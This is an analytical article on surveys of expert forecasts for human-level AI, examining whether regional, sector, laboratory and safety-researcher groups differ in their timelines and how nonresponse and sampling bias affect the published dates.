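A characteristic can explain the gap only if it is more common in one regional group and is associated with earlier or later dates. Age doesn't seem to meet the second condition. The published analyses use career stage instead of age, and in 2016 years since starting a PhD had no significant relationship with HLMI dates (p = 0.47). Neither did citation count (p = 0.45), and the regional difference remained large with both in the regression. Grace and colleagues also found no significant effect of time in the field or citations in 2023, although they had these details for only a little over 200 of the people who answered the HLMI question.

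Differences between research fields also look too small to explain a regional gap of several decades. The mix of venues could create a gap in the 2023 results if people from Asian universities published more at AAAI or IJCAI and authors at those conferences expected HLMI earlier. But authors who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave an HLMI date only about three months from that of authors who had not. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2017 survey by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who asked a nearly identical question. The median date was 2065 among the roboticists he surveyed and 2061 among the other AI experts, compared with 2057 among the machine learning researchers in ESPAI.

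This only partly tests the effect of subfield, because people at the same conference do very different work. A specialist in robot control may doubt HLMI for reasons that would not occur to someone who trains language models. ESPAI respondents report which area of AI they have worked in longest, but neither ESPAI paper compares the regions within each area.

The papers also don't compare the regions within each sector, but there is a limit to how much of the regional gap sector could explain. If 40% of the Asian group and 20% of the North American group worked in industry, roughly a fifth of any gap between industry and academia would carry over into the regional gap. Company researchers and academics would have to differ by around 55 years to produce a regional gap of 11 years this way.

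Language could matter if people reading in a second language overlook how strict "every task" is and think of most tasks instead. The European results partly fit this idea, since the group probably mixed native and non-native speakers and its answers fell between those of the other two groups. The Indian respondents are harder to explain this way, because many Indian universities teach computer science in English, yet the Asian group without its Chinese members seems to have given dates almost as early as the Chinese ones. Randomly assigning some people a translated questionnaire would test the idea directly, but neither ESPAI paper describes such a test.

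HLMI has to be cheaper than human workers, which is harder to achieve where wages are lower. If researchers from Chinese and Indian universities had wages at home in mind, they should have expected HLMI later than the Americans did, not sooner. Either they were thinking of wages elsewhere, or they paid little attention to cost, or they disagree with the Americans about the technology more than the difference in dates indicates.

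General optimism about technology might explain the earlier dates, and the 2023 answers about HLMI's long-run effect on humanity give this some support. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median respondent from an Asian university gave 15% to an extremely good outcome and 10% to one that was bad on balance, while the median respondent from a North American university gave 10% and 15%. But on a separate question about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the Asian median was 10%, twice the North American and European medians, which general optimism would not predict. The Asian group may instead expect AI to have larger effects, both good and bad, which would fit with expecting HLMI sooner. Grace and colleagues do not report a measure of general attitudes to technology, so they could not test whether optimism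 explains the earlier dates.

The answers about extinction could also mean that the groups use numbers differently. If people from Asian universities tend to write higher probabilities, they would give higher estimates both for extinction and for HLMI by any year named in the question. When they had to divide 100% among five outcomes, they could not raise every answer, and they gave the extremely bad outcome a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. However, a habit of writing high probabilities should also have brought forward their 2016 date for truck drivers, which was almost the same as the other group's. The truck driver dates are weak evidence because they come from a small number of answers.

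ESPAI's two answer formats allow a better test, because a habit of writing high probabilities cannot affect answers to the fixed-probabilities version. If the regional gap were much smaller in that version than in the fixed-years version, response style would probably explain a good part of it. The 2016 regression did not include an interaction between region and answer format, so it could not detect such a difference. In 2023, each version probably went to about 300 people from Asian universities and 200 from North American ones, enough for a useful comparison, but the paper does not report one.

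## Do industry researchers expect human-level AI sooner than academics?

A gap between employers could explain the regional gap only if company researchers and academics differed by about half a century. Many people assume that they do differ, because the heads of several AI companies have predicted human-level AI within a few years. But "industry" can mean very different people:

- Conference authors employed by companies. These are the industry respondents in ESPAI. Some of them may train the largest language models, while others work on fraud detection at a bank.
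- Staff of the leading AI laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They may be able to use systems that nobody outside the company has seen.
- Laboratory executives who speak in public. There are only a handful of them, and they choose when to give a date.

### Company researchers at AI conferences

The most informative estimate for conference authors comes from 289 forecasts of human-level machine intelligence made in 2019, which Zhang and colleagues analysed in *Forecasting AI Progress*. Their milestone was easier than ESPAI's. Machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, but not more cheaply. The fullest regression includes employer as well as undergraduate region, gender, career length, citations and question version.

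The coefficient for working in academia, on the same logarithmic scale as in the 2016 regression, is 0.176, so academics gave roughly 19% more years than similar people outside academia, a difference in the direction most people would expect. The standard error is 0.177, as large as the estimate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 16% fewer years to 69% more. If company researchers put the milestone 35 years away, the best estimate for academics would be 42 years, but anything from 30 to 59 would fit the data.

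This survey could easily have missed a real gap. With a standard error of that size, Zhang and colleagues had an 80% chance of finding a significant difference only if academics' forecasts were about 64% longer, such as 57 years against 35. They would have missed a true gap of ten years about seven times in ten. Overlap between the sectors weakened the test further. Of all respondents, 80% worked in academia and 35% in industry, so at least 15% did both, and the regression codes them as academics. If the 289 forecasters resembled the respondents as a whole, only about 58 of them worked entirely outside academia.

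The 2019 data are more useful for ruling out a very large gap between industry and academia. The interval above stops well short of the half-century needed to explain the regional gap. The regional difference also remained after employer and the other variables were added. The coefficient for an Asian first degree was −0.47 in the model with only demographic variables and −0.50 in the full one. The 49% in the paper's text seems to come from treating this coefficient as a percentage. Converted from logarithms, it means 38% or 39% fewer years, which is further from the 65% of 2016 than the published figure is. Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites these regressions to mention that none of the significant results, including the regional one, would survive a correction for multiple comparisons.

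ESPAI's 2023 round had nearly ten times as many respondents, but Grace and colleagues did not publish an HLMI date for each sector. They looked up personal details for 369 respondents, including whether each worked in industry or academia, and tested whether those details were associated with beliefs about HLMI's arrival and overall outcome. Most showed no significant association, and the exceptions they name are region and gender. Sector presumably had no significant association, though they do not report its result separately.

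If a quarter of the roughly 230 people who answered the HLMI question worked in industry, and individual probabilities had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the analysis had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 13 points. The aggregate forecast rose by an average of two points a year between 2027 and 2047, probably more slowly towards the end, so a 13-point difference corresponds to a gap of at least six years and perhaps more than ten. The analysis would usually have missed a gap of three or four years.

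The sectors also had similar expectations about the effects of HLMI, though industry respondents were slightly more hopeful. Their median probability was 12.75% for an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% among academics, and 30% for an outcome that was good on balance, compared with 25%. The two groups had identical medians for neutral, bad and extremely bad outcomes, and both had a median of 5% for human extinction or similar disempowerment. Industry researchers do not look like a separate community with its own view of AI.

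### Staff of the leading laboratories

LEAP's organisers recruited some laboratory staff deliberately. They chose 339 experts for their prominence and put each of them in one of four groups.

| LEAP group | Full panel | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors |
| Industry | 76 | 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |
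| Policy researchers | 119 | Staff of think tanks and other AI policy organisations |

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the Forecasting Research Institute describes the differences between these groups as small and rarely significant. The institute compared every pair of the four groups on 68 forecasts, such as the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist and the share of US electricity that AI will use. It found significant differences in 32 of the 408 comparisons, or 7.8%. If the groups did not differ at all, chance would produce about 20.

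The extra dozen is weak evidence of a difference, because the comparisons are not independent. One unusual sample of economists would affect three of the six pairs. The total also doesn't show which pairs the 32 came from, and only one of the six compares industry with computer science. Still, experts disagreed enough that their employer could have explained a lot of the variation, though it apparently didn't. Disagreement between experts made up 51% of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. For example, a quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, and another quarter expected less than 10%.

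These results are weaker evidence about laboratory staff than about the wider industry, because only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked for the five leading companies. If all 20 expected faster progress than each of the other 56, and those 56 held the same views as the rest of the panel, the industry median would fall just after the 20 laboratory staff and the fastest 18 of the others. That is about a third of the way through the range of ordinary expert opinion, counting from the fastest forecast, rather than in the middle. A split that extreme, repeated across 68 forecasts, should have produced far more than 32 significant differences. But if laboratory staff leaned towards faster progress while overlapping with everyone else, the industry median might hardly change.

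The comparison also covered the growth and effects of AI, not when AGI would arrive. Two people could both accept the median expert's forecast that AI will assist with 18% of work hours in 2030 and still expect AGI decades apart.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 about whether AI could automate AI research. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven interviewees worked for a frontier AI company (xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic), and four had previously done so. Nine were academics, ranging from PhD students to professors. Three more worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked for nonprofits.

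Most participants expected coding assistants to become more independent and eventually carry out whole research projects. The clearest difference between academics and laboratory researchers was that academics were more sceptical of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, faster each time, until they no longer need human help. The two participants who disliked the term "intelligence explosion" were both academics. But the division was not complete, since one professor expected people to become the bottleneck in AI research and companies to try to remove them from the process.

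Participants also disagreed about timing, but the difference Field and colleagues report between academics and laboratory researchers is about explosive growth, and it can't be converted into a difference in expected dates. A researcher could expect AI to automate AI research by 2030 and still doubt that explosive growth would follow, perhaps because experiments would have to wait for scarce computer chips. Another could think explosive growth almost certain once AI can do the research, but not expect AI to reach that point until 2060.

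The sample is too small to measure how common each view is. In a hypothetical case, six of the seven current laboratory researchers and four of the nine academics expect an explosion. Even with random samples, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven if laboratory researchers and academics did not differ overall.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 14% agreed to take part. They found seven participants through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through related conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from a training programme in AI safety research. The sample was not random, and academics who publish on self-improving AI may take an intelligence explosion more seriously than their colleagues do. If so, the gap between industry researchers and academics could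 be wider across the whole field than in the interviews. The analysis adds some uncertainty too, because the first author developed the coding scheme and Anthropic's Claude model did part of the classification.

A small set of interviews is better at showing why people hold their views than a survey that asks only for dates. Ten participants, for example, brought up the trade-off between using limited computing power for a company's own research and selling it to customers. Field and colleagues have shown that some laboratory researchers and academics reason differently about what happens after AI automates research. Measuring how far apart the two groups' timelines are would take a survey with many more laboratory staff.

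### What executives say in public

The Forecasting Research Institute also concludes in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert on its panel expects much slower progress than the leaders of frontier laboratories, who predict human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029.

The executives' predictions vary more than that range suggests. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI systems would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. The same month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. But in August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that something one could reasonably call AGI might be five to ten years away, possibly nearer to five. His estimate corresponds to 2030 to 2035, which is outside the range.

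The institute also compares some claims of different kinds. It compares the leaders' predictions with the panel's 23% for rapid progress, which is a predicted share of votes, not a probability. It also compares the median expert's forecast of 2% growth in white-collar employment by 2030 with a statement by Amodei that AI could raise overall unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. These two claims are compatible, because a panelist whose median forecast is 2% growth may also see a 15% chance of mass unemployment, and Amodei said only that it "could" happen, which doesn't imply a higher chance than that.

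Even so, these executives do seem to expect AGI much earlier than the typical panelist. LEAP's median expert later gave 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century, and Amodei's description, which refers to almost all humans and almost all things, is nearly as demanding as LEAP's definition. But public statements are a different kind of evidence from survey answers, so the difference is not a measured gap like those between ESPAI's groups.

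ESPAI respondents have to give a complete set of probabilities for a milestone they didn't define, while executives choose their own milestone and tend to say "probably" or "maybe" instead of giving a number. Altman's "probably" suggests a chance above 50%, but it could mean 55% or 90%. Hassabis's five to ten years could be the range he considers most likely or the earliest dates he takes seriously.

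Surveys also include people with unremarkable opinions. An executive who expects AGI in 2060 has little reason to announce it, and journalists have little reason to report it. The comparison is therefore between a few of the most outspoken people in the industry and the middle of LEAP's panel of 339, which would also look far more confident if reporters quoted only its four boldest members.

Industry leaders also make forecasts to audiences they want to influence. In March 2025, as part of an attempt to influence government policy, Anthropic told the US Office of Science and Technology Policy that it expected systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners by 2027. One startup founder told Field and colleagues that laboratories must raise another $20 billion every year, which depends on managing investors' expectations. He was explaining why companies would release their best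 models, but the same pressure applies to what their leaders say about the future. The executives may be sincere, but their statements combine what they believe with what they have reason to say, and a listener can't separate the two.

### Access, self-selection and incentives

If laboratory staff do expect AGI sooner than academics, it may be because they can see unreleased systems. Field and colleagues note that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. How much such a lead affects forecasts depends on how fast opinion is changing. ESPAI's date for HLMI moved 13 years closer in the roughly 15 months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, or about five years for every six months. If laboratory staff had reached the same conclusions six months before everyone else, their dates would have been about five years earlier at that time. Between 2016 and 2022, the date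 moved by only one year, so the same lead would have made a difference of about a month.

By this estimate, access could explain a gap of several years during a period of rapid change, but not a lasting gap of decades. Laboratory staff could gain more from access if the unreleased systems also changed how fast they expect progress to continue. The information gap may also be growing. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected companies to reserve models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected companies to release them publicly.

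Self-selection would lead industry researchers to give earlier dates even if they had no inside knowledge. People who expect AGI within ten years have a strong reason to join a company trying to build it, while people who think the approach will fail may prefer a university. Lab employees would then have taken their jobs because they already expected AGI soon, and their opinions would be no more informative than before they were hired.

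Incentives may lead employees who own shares to exaggerate to outsiders, or to believe what would make them rich and their work important. An anonymous survey removes most of the reason to exaggerate but does not prevent wishful thinking. A professor who has spent her career on an alternative to large language models also has reason to hope that those models fall short. The small differences between the sectors in ESPAI's outcome answers suggest that working for a company does not by itself make people much more optimistic, although few of those respondents may have worked at a leading laboratory.

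Following the same people through job changes would help distinguish between these explanations. If self-selection explains the gap, future laboratory staff should already give early dates as students and continue to do so after they leave. If access matters, their estimates should change after they join and drift back towards outside opinion once their knowledge is out of date. LEAP could record such changes because it surveys the same people repeatedly, but with 20 panellists from the leading companies, it will capture few moves into or out of them.

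Access and incentives are harder to tell apart because most laboratory staff have both, but some people have only one. An accountant at an AI company may own shares without using unreleased models, while an outside researcher hired to test those models has early access but no shares. If the tester gives earlier dates than similar academics, access is the more likely cause, though people who take such jobs are also self-selected. If the accountant gives earlier dates, incentives or self-selection would be a better explanation than access.

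A major release provides another test of what causes the gap, because outsiders then learn what insiders already knew. If the cause is early access, academics' dates should move towards those of laboratory staff in the following weeks. The gap should remain if it comes from incentives or self-selection. Accuracy could provide further evidence, since the Forecasting Research Institute plans to score LEAP's expert groups as its questions resolve. Laboratory staff should do better on questions about the next year or two if they know more, but should keep predicting more progress than occurs if their forecasts reflect wishful thinking.

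## Who is missing from the samples?

Thousands of researchers have told surveys when they expect human-level AI, but few of them build the largest models. LEAP has only 20 panelists from the leading companies, and ESPAI finds its respondents through conference papers, which many laboratory staff no longer write. There are three ways in which a survey can miss people:

- **Coverage.** Someone who belongs to the group never gets an invitation, perhaps because the organisers worked from a list that did not include her.
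- **Nonresponse.** She gets the invitation but declines or ignores it.
- **Attrition.** She joins a panel and later leaves it. This affects only studies that return to the same people, such as LEAP and XPT.

Payments and reminders can reduce nonresponse and attrition, but they do nothing for someone who is not on the list.

### From author lists to answers

For the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers published the year before. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses bounced or failed. Of the people at the remaining 18,459 addresses, 3,270 opened the survey and 2,778 answered at least one question. Those 2,778 respondents represent 15% of the working addresses and about 13% of the original names. The failed addresses may not be random, since university accounts often close when students graduate, and some of the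 people missed may have recently moved to a company.

| ESPAI round | Invited | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A random half of the authors at two venues | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 18,459 working addresses, six venues | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | 19,874 addresses, six venues | 2,052 | 10% |

The fall in the response rate after 2023 is slightly smaller than it looks. The 2024 rate of 10%, which comes from Portfolio, seems to count every address, and on that basis the 2023 rate would be 14%. Almost a quarter of the 2024 replies came from people invited by mistake, so the 10% is only a rough guide to how many eligible researchers answered. The organisers removed these replies, which left 1,580 respondents for the analysis. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 round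 had over a thousand more respondents.

These rates are ordinary for a large survey of specialists, though a survey with an ordinary response rate can still be badly biased. Grace and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis of 199 online surveys with a median response rate of 26%, which predicted a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. In 2022, 327 of 6,323 computational linguistics researchers (5%) answered a survey of their field. AI Impacts also points to a recent survey of AI researchers that was 50% larger than ESPAI's 2023 round and had a response rate of 4%.

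### How large the bias could be

Let r be the share of invited people who respond. R is the average probability that respondents give to HLMI by some year, and N is the average that non-respondents would have given. The average for everyone invited is

P = rR + (1 − r)N

The survey reports R, so its error is

R − P = (1 − r)(R − N)

In words, the bias is the non-respondents' share of the invited group times the difference between respondents and non-respondents.

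In 2023, respondents gave HLMI an average chance of 50% by 2047. If non-respondents would have given it 40%, the average for everyone, at a 15% response rate, would be 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 40% = 41.5%. If that average rose by one to two points a year after 2047, it would reach 50% between 2051 and 2056. A moderate difference of opinion between respondents and non-respondents would therefore make the published date four to nine years too early.

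A higher response rate reduces the error less than one might expect. With the same ten-point difference, the error would be 8.3 points at the 2022 rate of 17% and 9 points at the 2024 rate of 10%. If half the researchers had answered, it would still be 5 points.

Sampling error is small by comparison. With 1,714 answers and a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.4 points either side of the average. If respondents and non-respondents differed by only 1.7 points, nonresponse would cause an error of that size, and the confidence interval around the published curve would not account for it.

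The survey answers alone can't show how large the difference is. If all the non-respondents had said 0%, the average for everyone would be 7.5%, and if they had all said 100%, it would be 92.5%. Nobody thinks either extreme is realistic, but narrowing the range requires other evidence about the people who did not answer.

### What the 2023 check found

Grace and colleagues took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and used public information to identify each person's gender, region, PhD start year, citation count and sector. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Highly cited authors (those with 1,000 or more citations) responded at 69% of the overall rate, and people in Asia at 84%. The overall response rate was 15%, so roughly 10% of industry researchers, women and highly cited authors responded,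 and about 13% of people in Asia.

Some of these details were best guesses. It is also unclear who belongs to the Asian group, because the paper refers to "people in Asia" while AI Impacts' FAQ describes people who studied there as undergraduates.

The organisers could correct for the shortage of industry researchers by giving their answers more weight. Suppose a quarter of respondents worked in industry. Industry's share of non-respondents would then be 25% ÷ 0.61, or 41%, and its share of everyone invited would be 0.15 × 25% + 0.85 × 41%, or about 39%. Reweighting would therefore raise industry's share from 25% to 39%. If industry researchers put the probability of HLMI by 2047 five percentage points higher than academics did, the overall average would rise by 0.14 × 5 = 0.7 points, which would move the date by less than a year. Even a 20-point difference would raise the average by less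 than three points.

Correcting for region gives a similar result. Of the people who answered the HLMI question and whose region was known, about 39% took their first degree in Asia. If the 84% applies to them, they made up about 46% of the invited authors. They expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else, so weighting them correctly would make the overall date earlier by about 0.07 × 11 years, or nine months. AI Impacts also notes that this bias makes the published date too late. Reweighting by citations would probably change the date even less, since citation count had no significant relationship with HLMI dates.

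This kind of correction works only if the people who answered in each group hold the same views, on average, as those who did not. If respondents' answers in each sector were ten points higher on average than non-respondents' would have been, reweighting would give industry its correct share, but the overall average would still be 8.5 points too high, because the extra weight would go to the industry researchers who chose to answer. Public profiles show where people work and how often others cite them, but not when they expect HLMI.

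To measure the difference directly, the organisers could offer a few hundred non-respondents a much larger payment to answer just the HLMI question. A cheaper method would be to compare the forecasts of people who replied to the first email with those of people who replied only after several reminders. This assumes that late respondents are more like non-respondents. Grace and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

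### How well the organisers' defence works

Critics suspect that people with strong views about AI are more likely to take part in surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns, for example, that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The survey organisers reply that they paid respondents, kept the invitations vague, and found few people with an intense interest in the subject.

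In a 2023 survey pilot, Grace and colleagues offered $50 to one group of about 1,000 people and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers extended the offer to everyone. This is good evidence that payment brings in people who would otherwise have ignored the survey, but it reduces bias only if these people's views are closer than other respondents' views to those of the people still missing. Fifty dollars for about 16 minutes is worth more to a doctoral student than to a well-paid engineer, which may be one reason industry researchers and highly cited authors responded less often. In some countries, respondents could only donate the money, so the incentive also varied by region.

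The invitation emails gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. This probably keeps most people's views about human extinction from affecting whether they take part, but it works less well for views about timelines. A researcher who thinks long-range AI forecasts are worthless might decline because of that phrase. AI Impacts says a tiny informal poll suggested that opinion-based refusals might account for around 10% of non-respondents, though it doubts the figure is that high. If the figure were 10%, and these people would have given probabilities 30 points lower than everyone else, the bias would be 0.85 × 0.10 × 30, or about 2.6 points. That would make the published date one to three years too early.

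Some people also learned more about the survey before deciding whether to take part. The invitations linked to earlier ESPAI surveys and included some of the organisers' names and affiliations. AI Impacts reports similar response rates with different logos and affiliations, which suggests that recognising the organisers had little effect. Another 492 people, 15% of those who opened the survey, left without answering anything. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

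Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. If they gave HLMI by 2047 a probability 30 points higher than the other respondents did, they would raise the average by 2.3 points (0.076 × 30). Even if no non-respondents had thought about the question this much, the survey's estimated date would be off by only one or two years as a result.

In the survey, 10.3% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which rules out a sample dominated by enthusiasts. But "a great deal" is a high bar. About 40% of all respondents (1,113 people) chose either that or "a lot", which the survey explained as having thought enough to have one's own views. Nobody knows whether this share would be lower among non-respondents.

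AI Impacts' strongest argument is that, on extinction risk, respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of advanced AI gave the same median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, 5%, as the whole sample. The argument may not extend to timelines, because the HLMI date comes from averaging all respondents' probability curves, and a minority with extreme views can move an average more easily than a median. Grace and colleagues do not report separate HLMI dates for people who had thought more or less about the subject.

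The organisers have better evidence about bias from people who leave partway through. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey, and an average of 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. In 2022, only 73% finished, so later questions could have lost many more people with particular views. This makes the 2022 results a less reliable baseline for measuring change.

### When nonresponse changes a gap

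A biased average doesn't always mean a biased comparison. For groups A and B, the error in the difference between their average probabilities is

(1 − r_A)(R_A − N_A) − (1 − r_B)(R_B − N_B)

If people who expect HLMI soon are equally overrepresented in both groups, most of the error cancels when the groups are compared. Suppose 10% of industry researchers and 18% of academics respond, and in both groups respondents give HLMI by a given year a probability ten points higher than non-respondents would. The industry average is then 9 points too high and the academic average 8.2 points too high, so the difference between them is off by only 0.8 points.

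Comparing industry with academia can mislead when selection works differently in the two groups. A busy engineer might answer only if human-level AI fascinates her, while academics might answer surveys out of habit. If selection added 9 points to the industry average and nothing to the academic one, it could create a gap between sectors with identical views, or hide a gap if academics expected HLMI sooner. The small differences between the sectors in ESPAI are therefore compatible with a larger real gap in either direction.

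Asian researchers' lower response rate doesn't by itself create the regional gap, because it changes their weight in the overall average, not their answers. It would distort the gap only if the decision to respond depended on timelines more strongly in one region than another. To produce the whole 11-year gap, the resulting errors in the two regions would have to differ by roughly 10 to 20 points. That seems unlikely, but the demographic check can't rule it out.

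### Frontier laboratory staff

According to Portfolio, the 2024 ESPAI paper says its sample probably underweights researchers at frontier AI companies, because these companies have published less at the six venues in recent years. An engineer who spent 2023 training an unreleased model may have no paper from that year. If so, she isn't invited to take the survey, and her absence doesn't lower the response rate.

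Survey organisers could give more weight to laboratory researchers who still publish, but this could not fully make up for missing those who don't, because the two groups may do different work. Someone who publishes research on learning theory may know little more about her employer's next model than an academic does.

Coverage bias is calculated like nonresponse bias, using the missing group's share of the population instead of the non-respondents' share. Suppose uninvited laboratory staff make up 5% of all AI researchers and would give HLMI by 2047 a probability 30 percentage points higher than everyone else would. Including them would raise the overall average by only 1.5 points. But if they make up 20% of industry researchers, the industry average would rise by 6 points, which could bring the industry's estimated date forward by three to six years. Their absence could therefore hide a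 gap between industry and academia while hardly changing the overall date.

The absence of laboratory staff could also affect other comparisons. If the missing staff mostly took their first degrees in North America and expect HLMI early, the North American group's published date is too late, and the regional gap looks larger than it is. If many of them studied in Asia, the gap could instead look smaller than it is. ESPAI will also understate how much industry opinion has shifted over time if people who expect HLMI early stop publishing when they join a laboratory, because they will disappear from later rounds.

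### Recruitment into LEAP and XPT

LEAP's organisers avoid this problem by choosing people directly instead of through their papers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* says they looked for prominent experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, including highly cited AI scientists and technical staff at frontier companies.

Prominence is a matter of judgement, and there is no complete list of prominent experts from which to draw a random sample. Another team might have chosen a different 339 people, or included fewer policy researchers, who make up 35% of the sample. LEAP found only small differences between the groups, so the mix matters less than it would if they disagreed strongly.

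Choosing experts by prominence can still create or widen gaps between groups. Some policy researchers may have become influential by warning that AGI is close, and some economists may have become regular sources for journalists by doubting it. LEAP would then find a wider gap between the two professions than exists between their ordinary members. Prominence probably explains less of the difference between the ESPAI and LEAP dates. ESPAI has too few highly cited authors and LEAP seeks them out, but citation counts were only weakly related to HLMI dates in ESPAI.

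LEAP also takes much more time. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote explanations for their forecasts. At that pace, eight waves would take almost six hours. People who find forecasting AI tedious are unlikely to stay, and laboratory staff may have the least time. In the second wave, 57 (75%) of the 76 industry experts on the full panel took part, compared with 82% of policy researchers, 83% of computer scientists and 88% of economists. Chance could explain industry's lower turnout, and some experts may have joined the panel after that wave.

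At least 397 experts and superforecasters have been on the panel, and 264 of them, at most two-thirds, completed both the first and eighth waves. Some of the others may have missed only one wave. Departures can move a group's median date even if nobody changes their mind. If five panelists give dates of 2035, 2040, 2050, 2060 and 2070, their median is 2050. If the two with the latest dates leave, the median becomes 2040. Analysing only the people who answered both times removes this false trend, but the results describe only those who stayed.

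The superforecasters were selected differently. Most had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, and the rest had done well on a public forecasting site. If the mainly geopolitical questions in these competitions favoured people who expect little to change, selecting the winners would also favour people who expect AGI later. That could create or widen a gap between superforecasters and AI experts. XPT's superforecasters probably came from much the same pool, so a similar gap in both studies would not be two independent results.

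Of the XPT experts who estimated the risk of human extinction from AI, 59 specialized in AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks, and 15 studied existential risk in general. With so few AI specialists, adding or losing a few could change their median. The 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk ran from 0.49% to 10%, compared with 0.10% to 0.75% for the 88 superforecasters. People who study existential risk may also have chosen the work because they were already worried, so comparing them with superforecasters could exaggerate the gap between superforecasters and AI researchers in general. XPT's debates may also have introduced attrition bias. If the experts who disagreed most with the superforecasters left during the debates, the two groups would seem to have moved closer together even if nobody had been persuaded.

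LEAP's public sample raises the opposite concern, that its members may be too much like the experts. The typical member of the public expected generative AI to assist with 10% of US work hours in 2030, compared with 18% for the typical expert. To check whether careless answers could explain such differences, LEAP's organisers compared members of the public who had been accurate in other studies with those who had been inaccurate. Neither group consistently expected more progress. But the check was about effort and understanding, and it relied on people who had already taken part in other forecasting studies. If such people follow AI more closely than the rest of the public, and expect more from it as a result, the true gap between experts and the public is wider than LEAP's figures suggest. The sample also covers only the United States, so the gap could be different in India or China.

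## Do AI safety researchers give earlier dates?

AI safety researchers try to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm, for instance by working on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. They probably expect AGI sooner than other AI researchers do, but there is little direct evidence. No published survey seems to have asked a sample of safety researchers ESPAI's question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). ESPAI invites safety researchers who publish at the venues it samples but does not report a separate date for them, and none of LEAP's four expert groups is for safety researchers.

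### Recent surveys

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from a small 2026 meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk (threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects). In February, the organisers asked attendees for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 2033. The middle half of the answers ranged from 2031 to 2036, and none was later than 2045.

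AGI here meant AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The wording closely follows ESPAI's question about full automation of labor (FAOL), including the instruction to consider feasibility instead of adoption, but it allows almost a tenth of roles to remain unautomatable. That makes the threshold much easier to meet, because FAOL requires automating even the hardest occupation. The attendees' date is 65 years earlier than the 2098 that ESPAI respondents gave for FAOL in December 2024, but only nine years earlier than their 2042 for HLMI.

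Much of the nine-year difference could be due to the two surveys taking place at different times. ESPAI's HLMI date moved five years earlier in the fourteen months before December 2024. If it moved another five years earlier in the next fourteen months, AI researchers in general would have been predicting 2037 by the time of the meeting.

LEAP's experts answered their AGI question two or three months after the attendees did, and their median was 2050, 17 years later than the attendees' median. LEAP's definition is easier to meet in one way, because it leaves out physical work. Several attendees said that allowing for robots had made their own dates later, in one case by one to three years. LEAP's definition is harder to meet in other ways, because it requires AGI to match a 90th-percentile professional and most of the panel to agree that AGI exists. These differences could account for several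 of the 17 years, but probably not all of them, especially as LEAP's median already assumes that AGI arrives this century.

But the attendees are a poor sample of safety researchers. The organisers invited leaders rather than a cross-section of the field, and some of those leaders work on policy or on other existential risks. People who doubt that AI could be catastrophic were unlikely to be invited. Other studies of the field have the same problem. *Big Picture AI Safety*, for example, interviewed only people who were already at least partly persuaded that AI is an existential risk.

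*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compared safety researchers with academics and industry staff in a single survey of 111 people. It defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents chose when they thought AGI should be built, and most safety researchers picked "eventually, but not soon". The survey did not measure when they expected AGI to arrive.

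Two of the survey's other statements come closer to a forecast. Respondents rated their agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Both rows suggest that safety researchers expect AGI sooner. The first row is weaker evidence because it mixes timing with importance. A safety researcher who expects AGI in 2080 could still strongly disagree with the statement because they think preparing will take fifty years. The second row is about how AGI might be built, and someone who thinks current methods are enough has less reason to expect a long wait.

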